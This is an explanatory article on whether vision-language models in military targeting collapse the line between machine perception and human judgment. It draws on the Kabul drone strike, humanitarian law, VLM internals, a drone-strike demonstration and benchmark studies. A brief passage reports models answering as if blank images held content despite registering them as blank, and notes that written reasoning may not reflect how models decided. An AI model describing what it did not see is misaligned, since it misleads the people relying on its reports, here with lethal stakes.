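# Vision-language models in military targeting and the division between machine perception and human judgment

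## What does it mean to give machines perception and humans judgment?

Military targeting means finding people and things that an armed force may want to attack, deciding whether to attack them, and carrying out the attack. Software now does much of the finding. The usual tool is an object detector, a model that marks objects in an image and gives each a label and a score, such as "truck" with a score of 0.93. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so an analyst can also ask it what the people around the truck are doing.

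Since before VLMs were widely used, writers on military AI have recommended that machines detect and identify while humans supply contextual judgment, working out what a scene means and what anyone may do about it given the circumstances, the law and the mission. These proposals usually assume that the line between perception and judgment is reasonably clear and that humans are the better judges. A 2021 drone strike in Kabul casts some doubt on both assumptions.

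### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians. CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists the dead: Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker; three of his children; a cousin; and five more children aged two to seven.

The strike team worked from Qatar. It had intelligence that someone would use a Toyota Corolla in an attack, CBS News reports, and attackers had just killed 13 American service members. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, thought it "reasonable" to treat Ahmadi's car as a vehicle of interest because intelligence tied it to particular places, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. About eight hours of aerial surveillance followed. As Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before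 Kabul Drone Strike* recounts, analysts saw the driver load heavy, jug-like objects into the car and feared they were bomb-making materials, or even a bomb, but the objects were neither.

Said blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. None of these is a camera fault, and according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, Said placed the flaw in the "interpretation" of the intelligence. An object detector running on the same video could have labelled the car, the man and the containers correctly, but every label would have fitted an aid worker's errands as well as a bomber's preparations. The error came when people went from "a man is putting heavy containers into a car" to "a man is preparing an attack".

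The strike also seems to have involved a failure of perception. The review found evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch, as Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, but the strike went ahead. A detector set to flag people might have caught this evidence. One strike also can't establish an error rate. Said warned against extrapolating from a "very unique" event, though Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises questions about the methods of the whole drone programme. The case shows only that human interpretation can fail, with lethal results, even when the camera works. Anyone who wants to reserve interpretation for humans therefore needs a better argument than that machines are bad at it.

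### Where interpretation happens in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through deciding on and carrying out a strike, to assessing its effect. US doctrine for targets that come up at short notice has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In Kabul, finding began with the report about a Corolla. Fixing meant establishing which Corolla it was and where. Tracking took up the eight hours. The "target" step is when someone decides that the thing under surveillance is a lawful target, picks a weapon, estimates who else the strike will hurt and approves it. Engaging meant firing the missile, and assessing meant checking afterwards what it had hit.

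In Kabul, interpretation built up during the tracking, with each assumption resting on earlier ones, even though on paper the early steps belong to perception and the targeting step to judgment. By the time anybody had to approve a strike, the meaning of the scene seems to have been more or less settled. The assessment afterwards was also wrong. Gnych and Purkiss (2021), of the monitoring group Airwars, note that the military at first described a "righteous strike" against the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. It admitted a mistake on 17 September, after The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN had each investigated. If machines take over finding and tracking, they also take over much of the interpreting, unless their output is limited to very basic description.

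### The legal tests

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, sets tests that any strike has to meet. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, works through them in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Only some parts of the tests seem suited to a camera.

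Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, radars and warships are military objectives by nature, so an attacker who recognises one has established most of what the rule requires.

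Perception helps much less with everything else. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so. A weapon set to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may just as easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. If an object qualifies by purpose, the attacker has to establish what the enemy intends to do with it. Nothing about a Corolla is military, so the case for hitting Ahmadi's car depended entirely on what analysts thought the driver was going to do. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, establishes a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt.

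Attackers must spare combatants who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. A camera may be able to detect raised hands or a rifle on the ground, but the ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon can produce much the same sensor reading as one about to shoulder it. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A person can also change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds, so a correct reading can quickly become outdated.

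A civilian who directly participates in hostilities loses protection from attack for as long as the participation lasts. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief loses protection during the theft if he means to help the enemy side, but keeps it if he is stealing for personal gain. The two thefts might look identical on video, so even a perfect recording may not settle the legal question. The ICRC says an attacker has to assess "status, conduct, intent and causality". Video shows conduct, and sometimes status if there is a uniform, but someone has to infer the person's intent and the causal link between the conduct and the harm that follows.

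Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Counting the people near a target is perception, but estimating who will be there when the missile lands is a forecast. So is estimating indirect harm, which the ICRC thinks attackers should include however distant in time or place, as long as they can reasonably foresee it. Attackers must then weigh the harm against the advantage, and the two have no common unit. Destroying identical objects can bring different advantages depending on the state of the wider campaign, and governments disagree about whether to measure advantage strike by strike or over an attack as a whole. This weighing is about as far from perception as targeting gets, but every earlier mistake still carries into it. For example, the advantage weighed in Kabul was preventing a bombing that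 Ahmadi was not planning.

### Where the proposals draw the line

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) give the best-known economic version of this idea in *Prediction and Judgment*. They describe modern AI as a "better, faster, and cheaper form of statistical prediction" (reprinted on the website OODA Loop). When one input to a decision falls in price, the inputs used with it become more valuable. For prediction, those are good data and clear judgment, which are often scarce in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that rely more on AI to depend more on people, and they expect a good deal of friction and controversy. They had already made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

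Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises their scheme as data, prediction, judgment and action, and explains prediction as the interpretation of the data. Judgment means choosing how to act in line with goals and values. Whether the Corolla is carrying a bomb is therefore a question for prediction, and a machine with good enough data could in principle answer it. This gives machines a larger role than the slogan "machines see, humans judge" suggests. Humans keep questions like how sure to be before firing and how much risk to bystanders to accept, which is a narrower job than contextual judgment. In these terms, the analysts who misread Ahmadi's errands were doing prediction, the work the scheme gives to machines.

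Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, bases the division of work on the strengths of people and machines. His 2016 article "Centaur Warfighting" is named after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. In a passage that *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes, Scharre argues for "hybrid cognitive architectures" that combine the precision and reliability of automation with the robustness and flexibility of people. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, gives a fuller explanation, calling machine intelligence "brittle" because it beats people at narrow tasks but fails, often badly, outside the limits of its programming. People can adapt and handle ambiguity, so the article concludes that decisions requiring judgment or creativity should stay with them.

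If the division between machine perception and human judgment depends on which is better at each task, it has to move as their skills change, and in Kabul people handled an ambiguous scene badly. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, object to the centaur image for a different reason. They suspect that AI systems will direct human fighters in key areas of future war, which would make the machine the head and the human the body.

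The ICRC is concerned with autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once someone activates them, select and engage targets without further human action. It accepts that machines can carry out "certain technical tasks". Determining whether an attack is lawful is for humans, who remain accountable for it. Several arguments run together here, and they are worth pulling apart because better machines would affect them differently:

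- Weapons that match sensor readings to a profile cannot read the many contextual signs that a person is protected. This is a claim about capability, and progress could weaken it.
- The duties of IHL fall on commanders and combatants, who cannot delegate their legal determinations to a machine process. A cleverer machine leaves this untouched.
- The user of an autonomous weapon does not know who or what will trigger it, or exactly when, and so has to judge every possible strike in advance. This is mostly a problem of timing. It would not arise in the same way for a person who looks at one target and decides.

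The ICRC recommends that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. The draft ban in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty against those mines.

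### Two policy formulas

Governments have described the human role in terms that are open to interpretation. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. How much is appropriate depends on the case. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which Sari quotes in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), is close to the ICRC's. Because the directive is departmental policy and not statute, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to legislate a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions.

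The international phrase comes from the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts that meets under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep autonomous weapons within the law. The draft is more detailed than the American phrase. Under the draft, a human has to assess the legal obligations, and states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. States also should not let a weapon significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning in real time.

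The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. In November, states agreed to further talks aimed at regulation by 2028, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

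Neither phrase specifies whether the human has to read the scene or may rely on a machine's reading of it. A commander who approves a strike after a machine has reported a bomb in the car is exercising some kind of judgment. The UN draft also covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. The ICRC's position paper likewise excludes decision-support systems, which find, rank or describe possible targets for a human who decides. Yet a VLM fits more naturally in those systems than in an autonomous weapon, and the Kabul strike was broadly similar, with people making the decision at the end of a long chain of other people's interpretations.

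### A label from a fixed list

The proposals could be vague about interpretation because they assumed a machine that returns a label from a fixed list and has no information about the surrounding situation. The ICRC states this assumption most explicitly. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when sensor readings such as heat, shape or speed match a "generalized target profile", and it counts mines among such weapons. *Targeting People* (2019), by the weapons-law campaign group Article 36, raises a similar objection to "signature strikes", which are drone attacks on unidentified men with characteristics that the attacker associates with terrorism. It argues that the categories used to select these men do not match legal categories such as direct participation in hostilities or hors de combat closely enough.

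An object detector run on the Kabul footage illustrates the assumption. It might return "car", "person" and "bottle", each with a bounding box and a confidence score. Its labels do not include "errand" or "attack in preparation". Adding them would not help much, because the detector works from the pixels alone, without the intelligence report or any information about the driver's job or what happened at the previous stop. Nobody needs to enforce the boundary between perception and judgment here, because the detector cannot express a judgment.

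That was a fair description of most machine vision when Scharre wrote in 2016, and it was still reasonable when Goldfarb and Lindsay first made their argument in 2020. A VLM given the same frames and the text of the intelligence report can answer that the driver appears to be loading explosives, so the analyst gets what the camera showed and what the model inferred from it in a single sentence.

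## How does a vision-language model get from pixels to a statement about context?

Suppose a drone photographs a man lying beside a rifle, near a damaged truck. An object detector might return "person" with a score of 0.94, "rifle" with 0.81 and "truck" with 0.97, along with the coordinates of three boxes. A VLM might return "A wounded man is lying next to a damaged truck, with his rifle out of reach." If that is true and the man has stopped fighting, he is probably hors de combat and nobody may attack him. (The example is hypothetical, including the scores and the model outputs.)

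### What the detector does

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes how R-CNN, a well-known family of object detectors, works. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its deeper layers to parts of objects. Another component proposes boxes that might contain objects. For each box, the detector takes the matching part of the network's output, resizes it to a standard shape and passes it to a classifier, which assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list.

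Developers train the classifier on images that people have labelled. The penalty for each example is $-\log p(y \mid I)$, where $p(y \mid I)$ is the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label $y$ for image $I$. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Most VLM training uses the same type of penalty, with captions or words in place of labels.

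A programmer could add a rule that measures the gap between the man's box and the rifle's. To determine whether the rifle is out of reach, the rule would also need the scale of the image, which it might calculate from the drone's altitude. It would also need information on whether the man can still move, but the detector has no label for that.

### From patches to vectors

A VLM usually starts with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side. A colour patch of that size is a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3). The transformer multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector, a list of numbers that later layers can use, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It then applies self-attention, which turns each patch's vector into a weighted mixture of all the patches' vectors, with weights that depend on what the patches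 contain. After several rounds, in an image of a man, a rifle and a truck, the vector for the man's hand can also carry information about the rifle and the truck.

Smaller patches preserve more detail but make the model slower and more expensive to run, as Vo notes. Many designs therefore compress the result. The model in *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), for example, merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector. With 16-pixel patches, one vector would cover a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If each pixel shows 5 cm of ground, that square is 1.6 metres across, longer than a rifle. The model would have to preserve whether the man's hand is touching the weapon as a small detail within one or two vectors.

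### Matching images with captions

At this point the vectors have no connection to words. A common way to create one is contrastive training, which rewards the model for matching images with their own captions. CLIP, the model that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, learned this way from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Vo gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, in two halves. Together they are:

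$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ji}}}\right], \qquad S_{ij}=\frac{\hat v_i^{\top}\hat u_j}{\tau}$$

Here $N$ is the number of image-caption pairs the model processes together. An image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for caption $j$. Scaled to length one, these vectors are $\hat v_i$ and $\hat u_j$. Their product $\hat v_i^{\top}\hat u_j$ measures how closely they point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the model learns, and a smaller $\tau$ exaggerates small differences in similarity. $S_{ij}$ is the resulting similarity score between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $S_{ii}$ is the score for a correct pair. The left-hand logarithm rewards picking the right caption for an image, and the right-hand one, the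 right image for a caption.

In an example with three image-caption pairs, the drone image might score 5 with its own caption and 2 and 1 with the others. Its own caption would then get a probability of about 0.94, and the penalty would be about 0.07. If the caption that scored 2 also scored 5, the probability would fall to about 0.50 and the penalty would rise to about 0.70. Training would then push that wrong caption's vector away from the image's.

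This loss does not check whether a caption is true. If pictures of men lying beside wrecked trucks often come with text about casualties, training will pull such pictures towards the word "casualty", whatever happened to the men. The system therefore contains some interpretation before it writes anything. Fine detail affects the loss only if it helps to tell one caption from another. Consistent with this, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that when vision was added to an already trained language model, a ready-made contrastive encoder did worse than one trained from scratch alongside the language model, mostly on reading text, charts and questions that depend on close looking. The two encoders did about equally well when the language model also started from scratch, so the weakness may lie partly in how the components fit together.

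### Naming the target in ordinary words

Contrastive training also makes open-vocabulary detection possible, in which an operator describes the target in ordinary words instead of choosing from a fixed list. The system turns a phrase such as "man lying beside a truck" into a vector and compares it with candidate regions of the image. In Vo's version, region $j$ gets a score $s_j$ for how well it fits the phrase, and its probability is $e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$, where the sum is over all the regions. Some VLMs skip this comparison and, when prompted to "draw a box around the red car", write out the box's coordinates as text.

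This is an advantage for an army, which can't collect thousands of labelled images of every vehicle an enemy might improvise. CLIP was also much more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image than conventional classifiers that matched it on the standard test. But an operator can just as easily type "wounded man" or "enemy fighter". The output is still a box and a score, as it would be for a truck, so it looks just as much like plain perception.

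The formula also makes the probabilities add up to one across the regions, so some region always scores highest, even if the image contains no enemy fighter. Designers have to add a minimum score or a "none of these" option, and someone has to choose the threshold.

### From vectors to a sentence

To get sentences, developers attach the image encoder to a language model, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. The visual vectors usually have the wrong length and meaning for the language model, so a connector translates them. In LLaVA, an influential early design from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector is a single matrix:

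$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

$Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors, $W$ is the learned matrix, and $H_v$ holds the translated vectors, which have the same length as the language model's word vectors. Newer connectors are often small neural networks that work on much the same principle. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the translated patch vectors in the Qwen2.5-VL models go into the language model's input like any other tokens.

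Flamingo, an earlier system that Vo describes, joins the parts differently. It leaves the language model unchanged and inserts extra layers through which the text can draw on the visual vectors. Some recent models drop the separate encoder and feed lightly processed patches straight into one large network. Most models still combine a separately trained encoder with a language model, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). The language model in this arrangement receives only what the encoder and connector pass on, so *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls it "blind" to the raw signal.

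The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is:

$$p(a \mid I, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, v, q)$$

The image is $I$, and $v$ is the set of visual vectors computed from it. The prompt $q$ includes any accompanying intelligence text. The answer $a$ consists of $n$ tokens, $a_1$ to $a_n$, and $\prod$ means that the token probabilities are multiplied together. Each token depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it.

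Suppose the answer so far is "The man appears to be". The model might give "wounded" a probability of 0.5, "resting" 0.3 and "hiding" 0.2. These are probabilities for the next word, so 0.5 isn't necessarily the chance that the man is wounded. A real model would also give some probability to "injured" or "hurt", which mean nearly the same thing as "wounded". The analyst normally sees only the finished sentence, without the probabilities.

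The words a model has already written also affect the words that follow. If it has described a man as "wounded", it becomes more likely to add "with his rifle out of reach", whereas "with his rifle close at hand" may fit better after "hiding". An analyst could read the rifle's position as a second observation that supports the first, even though the model may have written it partly because of the first.

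### One image, several descriptions

The table shows how the output might change with the accompanying text while the image stays the same.

| Text given with the image | Possible output | What it suggests about the man |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe this image." | A man is lying on the ground near a damaged truck. There is a rifle beside him. | Very little about his legal status |
| "Does anyone here need medical help?" | Yes. A wounded man is lying by the truck, with his rifle out of reach. | He may be hors de combat |
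| "List threats to the approaching convoy." | An armed man is lying prone behind a wreck, which gives him cover. | He may be a lawful target |
| "Describe this image", with a report that a sniper is using wrecks as cover | A man, possibly the reported sniper, is lying beside a wreck with his rifle within reach. | He may be a lawful target |
| "Describe this image", with a report that the truck has just hit a mine | The driver appears to have been hurt in the explosion and is lying beside his truck. | He may be hors de combat, or a civilian |

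"Out of reach" and "within reach" here describe the same gap between a hand and a rifle. In a design like LLaVA's, the encoder processes the image without the prompt, so even the visual vectors $v$ are identical in all five rows. Only $q$ changes, and the difference between the descriptions arises inside the language model.

It is reasonable for a VLM to use the reports, because they are evidence. A competent analyst would also look at the scene differently after hearing about a sniper or a mine. But the VLM's output blends the report with the image, so if the report is wrong, the description can look like confirmation from the camera when it mostly repeats the report. The Kabul analysts made a similar mistake without using a VLM.

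The convoy prompt is harder to defend because "List threats" contains no evidence about this man but can still bias the description towards danger. An army might put such a prompt into its software once and run it on every image.

### Where "wounded" comes from

Much of the interpretation probably starts in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general data. The Youtu-VL team trained its model on 15.2 trillion tokens, and in the early stages only 10 to 15 per cent of the material combined images with text. A model trained on that mix would learn from text much of what it associates with gunmen, wrecks and injuries.

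*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the language model can contribute to a vision-language model's answers. The team connected GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and no vision, to an existing image encoder. They left both unchanged and trained only the connector, which has about 50 million parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions about images, the combined system got 56.8 per cent right with the images and 42.3 per cent without them. Random guessing would have scored 12.2 per cent.

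The result shows that a fluent and correct answer about an image need not depend on the image. It doesn't mean that three quarters of a battlefield description would come from the language model, because exam questions and their answer options contain far more clues than the prompt "describe this image". The language model's contribution also varied a lot by subject. On accounting questions in MMMU, a related test, images raised the score from 36.7 to 56.7 per cent because they held figures that the questions did not repeat. On art questions, the score was 63.3 per cent without the images and 56.7 per cent with them.

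The model was particularly weak at comparing images. On questions about several pictures, giving the model the pictures raised its score only from 37.8 to 39.6 per cent, and nearly half the responses contained no usable answer. Lee and colleagues had trained the connector only on single images, so other VLMs may do much better. Still, judging whether a man on the ground is wounded or waiting often requires comparing frames to see whether he moved.

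Later training shapes how a model describes what it receives. *GroundAnything* (2026) gives a typical sequence for a VLM. The developers first trained only the connector, using images with captions. They then trained the parts together on text and images, and finally added questions, instructions and video. In the examples with images, the loss covered only the answers the model was supposed to write. The model therefore learned to produce the kind of answer in its training data, so the people or programs that wrote those answers had a lot of influence over it.

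The training examples are often written by another model. Lee and colleagues used Kimi-K3 to write the questions and answers for all 131,072 of their training conversations, and Vo notes that GPT-4 wrote many of LLaVA's. If the model writing the examples tends to call people on the ground "injured", the model trained on them will probably do the same. Later training can also change whether a model works through a problem before answering. Lee and colleagues found that training on examples with the reasoning left blank suppressed reasoning, and they needed a further round of training with rewards to restore it. Even when a model does write out its reasoning, that text may not reflect how it reached its answer.

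The output can also depend on chance, because a system can either pick the most probable next token every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A temperature setting, separate from the temperature $\tau$ in the contrastive loss, controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the model in the earlier example would write "wounded" in about 50 per cent of runs, "resting" in about 30 per cent and "hiding" in about 20 per cent. At 0.5, "wounded" would rise to about 66 per cent. Two analysts could therefore submit the same image with the same prompt and get descriptions with opposite legal implications. Always picking the most probable token makes the output more repeatable, but it also hides how close the alternatives were.

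### From description to action

A vision-language-action model takes in an instruction and video of the surroundings, and puts out commands that steer a robot, drone or vehicle. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that developers make one by training a VLM further on instructions in ordinary language, matched in time with video and data from the robot. When a VLM calls the man wounded, someone can question that sentence, but a vision-language-action model may steer a drone towards him without ever putting its interpretation into words.

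In February 2026 Scout AI (2026), a Californian defence start-up, publicised a demonstration of Fury, software that uses vision-language models. Fury directed a ground vehicle and several drones at a test site in central California. By the company's account, a commander stated an objective in plain language, and Fury drew up a plan, submitted it for approval and then gave each vehicle its task. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next actions. It finished by assessing the damage, so one system was involved in most of the targeting cycle.

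According to TechSpot, a technology news site, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. The smaller models issued commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. A drone destroyed the target, an unarmed truck, with an explosive charge. Scout AI says Fury writes its instructions in JSON, a structured text format that each vehicle's own software can read, so an army would not have to replace its existing flight controls.

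Nearly all of this rests on what Scout AI has said and filmed. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* cites only the company, and TechSpot draws partly on what Scout AI's chief executive told WIRED. Scout AI's announcement gives no error rate or count of failed attempts. The video is decent evidence that a plain-language order can lead to an explosion using real hardware. It is much weaker evidence about judgment, because a truck set out as a test target presents none of the difficulties of judging a man lying beside a rifle.

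The accounts also leave the human role unclear. Scout AI stresses that the commander approved the plan and that an operator stayed "in the loop for supervision". TechSpot reports that the strike took place without human intervention in real time, and that the drone received "computational clearance" to detonate. Both accounts could be true if the operator watched without intervening. But approving a plan to destroy a truck is different from looking at a particular truck and confirming it is the right one. If nobody confirmed the target, Fury worked as an autonomous weapon system in this test, despite the approval at the start.

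Scout AI told reporters that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment. Intelligence Community News reported that the company raised $100 million in April to continue development. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs this sort of work to stay competitive, but warns that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

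Fury builds on existing language models, which is part of the difficulty. According to OODA Loop, Scout AI's technology chief, Collin Otis, compares this approach to recruiting soldiers at 18, when they already have a "base level of intelligence". The comparison leaves out that these models learned from someone else's data, and that Scout AI's own training has to correct whatever they learned that is wrong for war.

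## Can seeing and judging still be separated inside such a system?

A VLM can describe and judge in one sentence, as in the example of the wounded man beside the truck. Whether this ends the division between seeing and judging depends on which division people mean.

Separation by component means one part of the system reads the image and another reasons about the result. Separation by output means the commander receives descriptions without recommendations mixed in. Separation by responsibility means a human answers for the judgment, whatever the software did. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a VLM with a separate image encoder might still print "strike the truck", while an undivided network could print only "truck, 40 metres from the road".

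### Where seeing ends inside the network

Some of a VLM's seeing happens in its language model, so the joint between the image encoder and the language model does not fully separate seeing from reasoning. In *Bring Reason to Vision*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blended the language component of a VLM with language models trained on mathematics, at a ratio of nine to one. One blend raised the VLM's score on the maths questions in a visual test from 25.4 to 28.9 per cent, but lowered its score on general visual questions from 51.7 to 48.7. By disabling layers, the team found that perception depended mostly on early layers and mathematical reasoning on middle and late ones. After the blending, though, every layer contributed to reasoning.

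Models without a separate encoder lack even that point of separation, though some specialisation remains. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without an encoder and found that the early layers of the language model took over the encoder's job. In *SkyNative*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a model for satellite and aerial images that has no pretrained encoder. It keeps separate parameters for image and text but lets the two interact at every layer.

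Later layers can also change what earlier ones got right. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to report which numbered dot a line would hit. The correct digit was the leading candidate in the model's middle layers. When the prompt framed the question as a visual judgment, the late layers replaced the correct digit with a wrong one, matching the error that people make. The test had only ten trials per prompt, but it suggests that engineers can't pick a layer and call everything before it perception.

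### The controlled-input experiment

A cleaner test puts a written report between seeing and deciding. Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) did this in *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, using 55 ten-second clips they recorded from a small drone's viewpoint in the video game Battlefield 6. Twenty clips showed destroyed tanks or infantry fighting vehicles, ten showed working tanks, and ten working infantry fighting vehicles. The other 15 showed trucks, excavators and similar vehicles that a detector might mistake for tanks.

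An open-vocabulary detector, Grounding DINO, searched each clip for a "military tank" and passed the highest-scoring frame to four small VLMs with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The VLMs were compressed and ran on a laptop to approximate a drone's limited computing power. Each had to reject the false tanks, tell working vehicles from destroyed ones, and tell tanks from infantry fighting vehicles.

Barkley and colleagues then gave the models five scenarios, each with three objectives: a working tank, a truck and a destroyed tank. A model acting as scout wrote a report on each image. A model acting as commander read the three reports, but did not see the images, and chose where to send a single explosive drone. The right choice was always the working tank. In the ordinary version, one model played both roles, with its memory cleared in between. In the "controlled input" version, every commander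 read the same reports, which Qwen3-VL-8B had written.

| Model | Rejecting false tanks | Working or destroyed | Type of vehicle | Right target, own reports | Right target, shared reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80% | 47.5% | 55% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.3% | 70% | 70% | 20% | 100% |

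Gemma3-12B's job as commander was the same in both versions and only the reports changed, so its rise from 20 to 100 per cent suggests that bad reports were the main cause of its failures. The perception test is consistent with this, because the model labelled every destroyed vehicle correctly but also called 60 per cent of the working ones destroyed. Good reports didn't help Gemma3-4B, however, and in one case it passed over a working T-72 tank because of an overturned American tank that was in none of the reports.

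So perception and reasoning can fail separately, and would need different fixes. A better image encoder might improve Gemma3-12B's performance but would do little for Gemma3-4B as a commander. The overall score hides this difference because it puts Gemma3-4B ahead, at 40 per cent against 20, even though Gemma3-12B is clearly the better commander when it doesn't have to interpret the images itself.

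The test had only five scenarios, but Gemma3-12B's rise from one right choice to five is hard to attribute to luck. A commander guessing at random among three objectives would get all five right about 0.4 per cent of the time. Gemma3-4B's fall from two right choices to none may mean nothing, since a random guesser would get all five wrong about 13 per cent of the time. The grading instructions also list the working tank as Objective A. If the order never changed, a model that habitually picks the first option would have scored perfectly.

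The decision was also very easy. The commander's prompt stated that every object was hostile, that an operational tank was the greatest threat, and that trucks and destroyed vehicles mattered less. The reports labelled each vehicle "OPERATIONAL" or "DESTROYED", so the commander only had to match a label to a rule. There were no civilians, nobody was surrendering, and there was no expected harm to weigh, so the experiment's "tactical reasoning" was far from contextual judgment. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose instructions included the right answer, graded the written reasoning and gave Gemma3-12B 3.4 out of 10 when Gemma used its own reports and 9.8 when it used the shared ones.

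Dividing errors into perception and reasoning may also be too coarse. In a published example, Gemma3-12B reported a working tank as destroyed, which is a failure of perception. But it also argued for striking Objective C and then selected Objective B, so its choice did not match its reasoning. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) found a related gap between what models detect and how they answer when researchers replaced images with black rectangles. In all nine models tested, a simple classifier could identify blank images from the model's internal activity with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Yet Pixtral-12B, one of the nine, answered as if there were something to see in 72 per cent of cases, even though the network contained the information that the image was blank. Newer Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, so training can apparently close much of this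 gap.

A model can give the right answer even when it misreads the image. According to *Do You See Me* (2025), 29 per cent of the correct answers from Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best model in that test, contained a mistake about what was in the image.

### Rebuilding the separation

Engineers can put seeing and judging in different models. Wang, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, simulated battles between teams of five unmanned ground vehicles in an arena of 30 by 16 metres. In their design, a VLM turns an overhead view into a structured description, and a smaller language model turns that description into orders. They compared this design with a single VLM that did both jobs and had learned from the same simulated expert.

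Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the two-part system won 83 per cent of the time and the single VLM 67 per cent. Against opponents trained by reinforcement learning, the figures were 80 and 71 per cent. The two-part system also decided faster and described the scene more accurately. Wang and colleagues think the VLM reads images better when it doesn't also have to plan and write long answers.

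These are averages over ten simulated experiments for each pairing, and the two-part system had an extra 3-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may come from size. Without the expert training, the two-part system led by only four percentage points against either opponent. Still, the study is decent evidence that systems using VLMs can keep perception and judgment in separate components, and that doing so may even improve performance.

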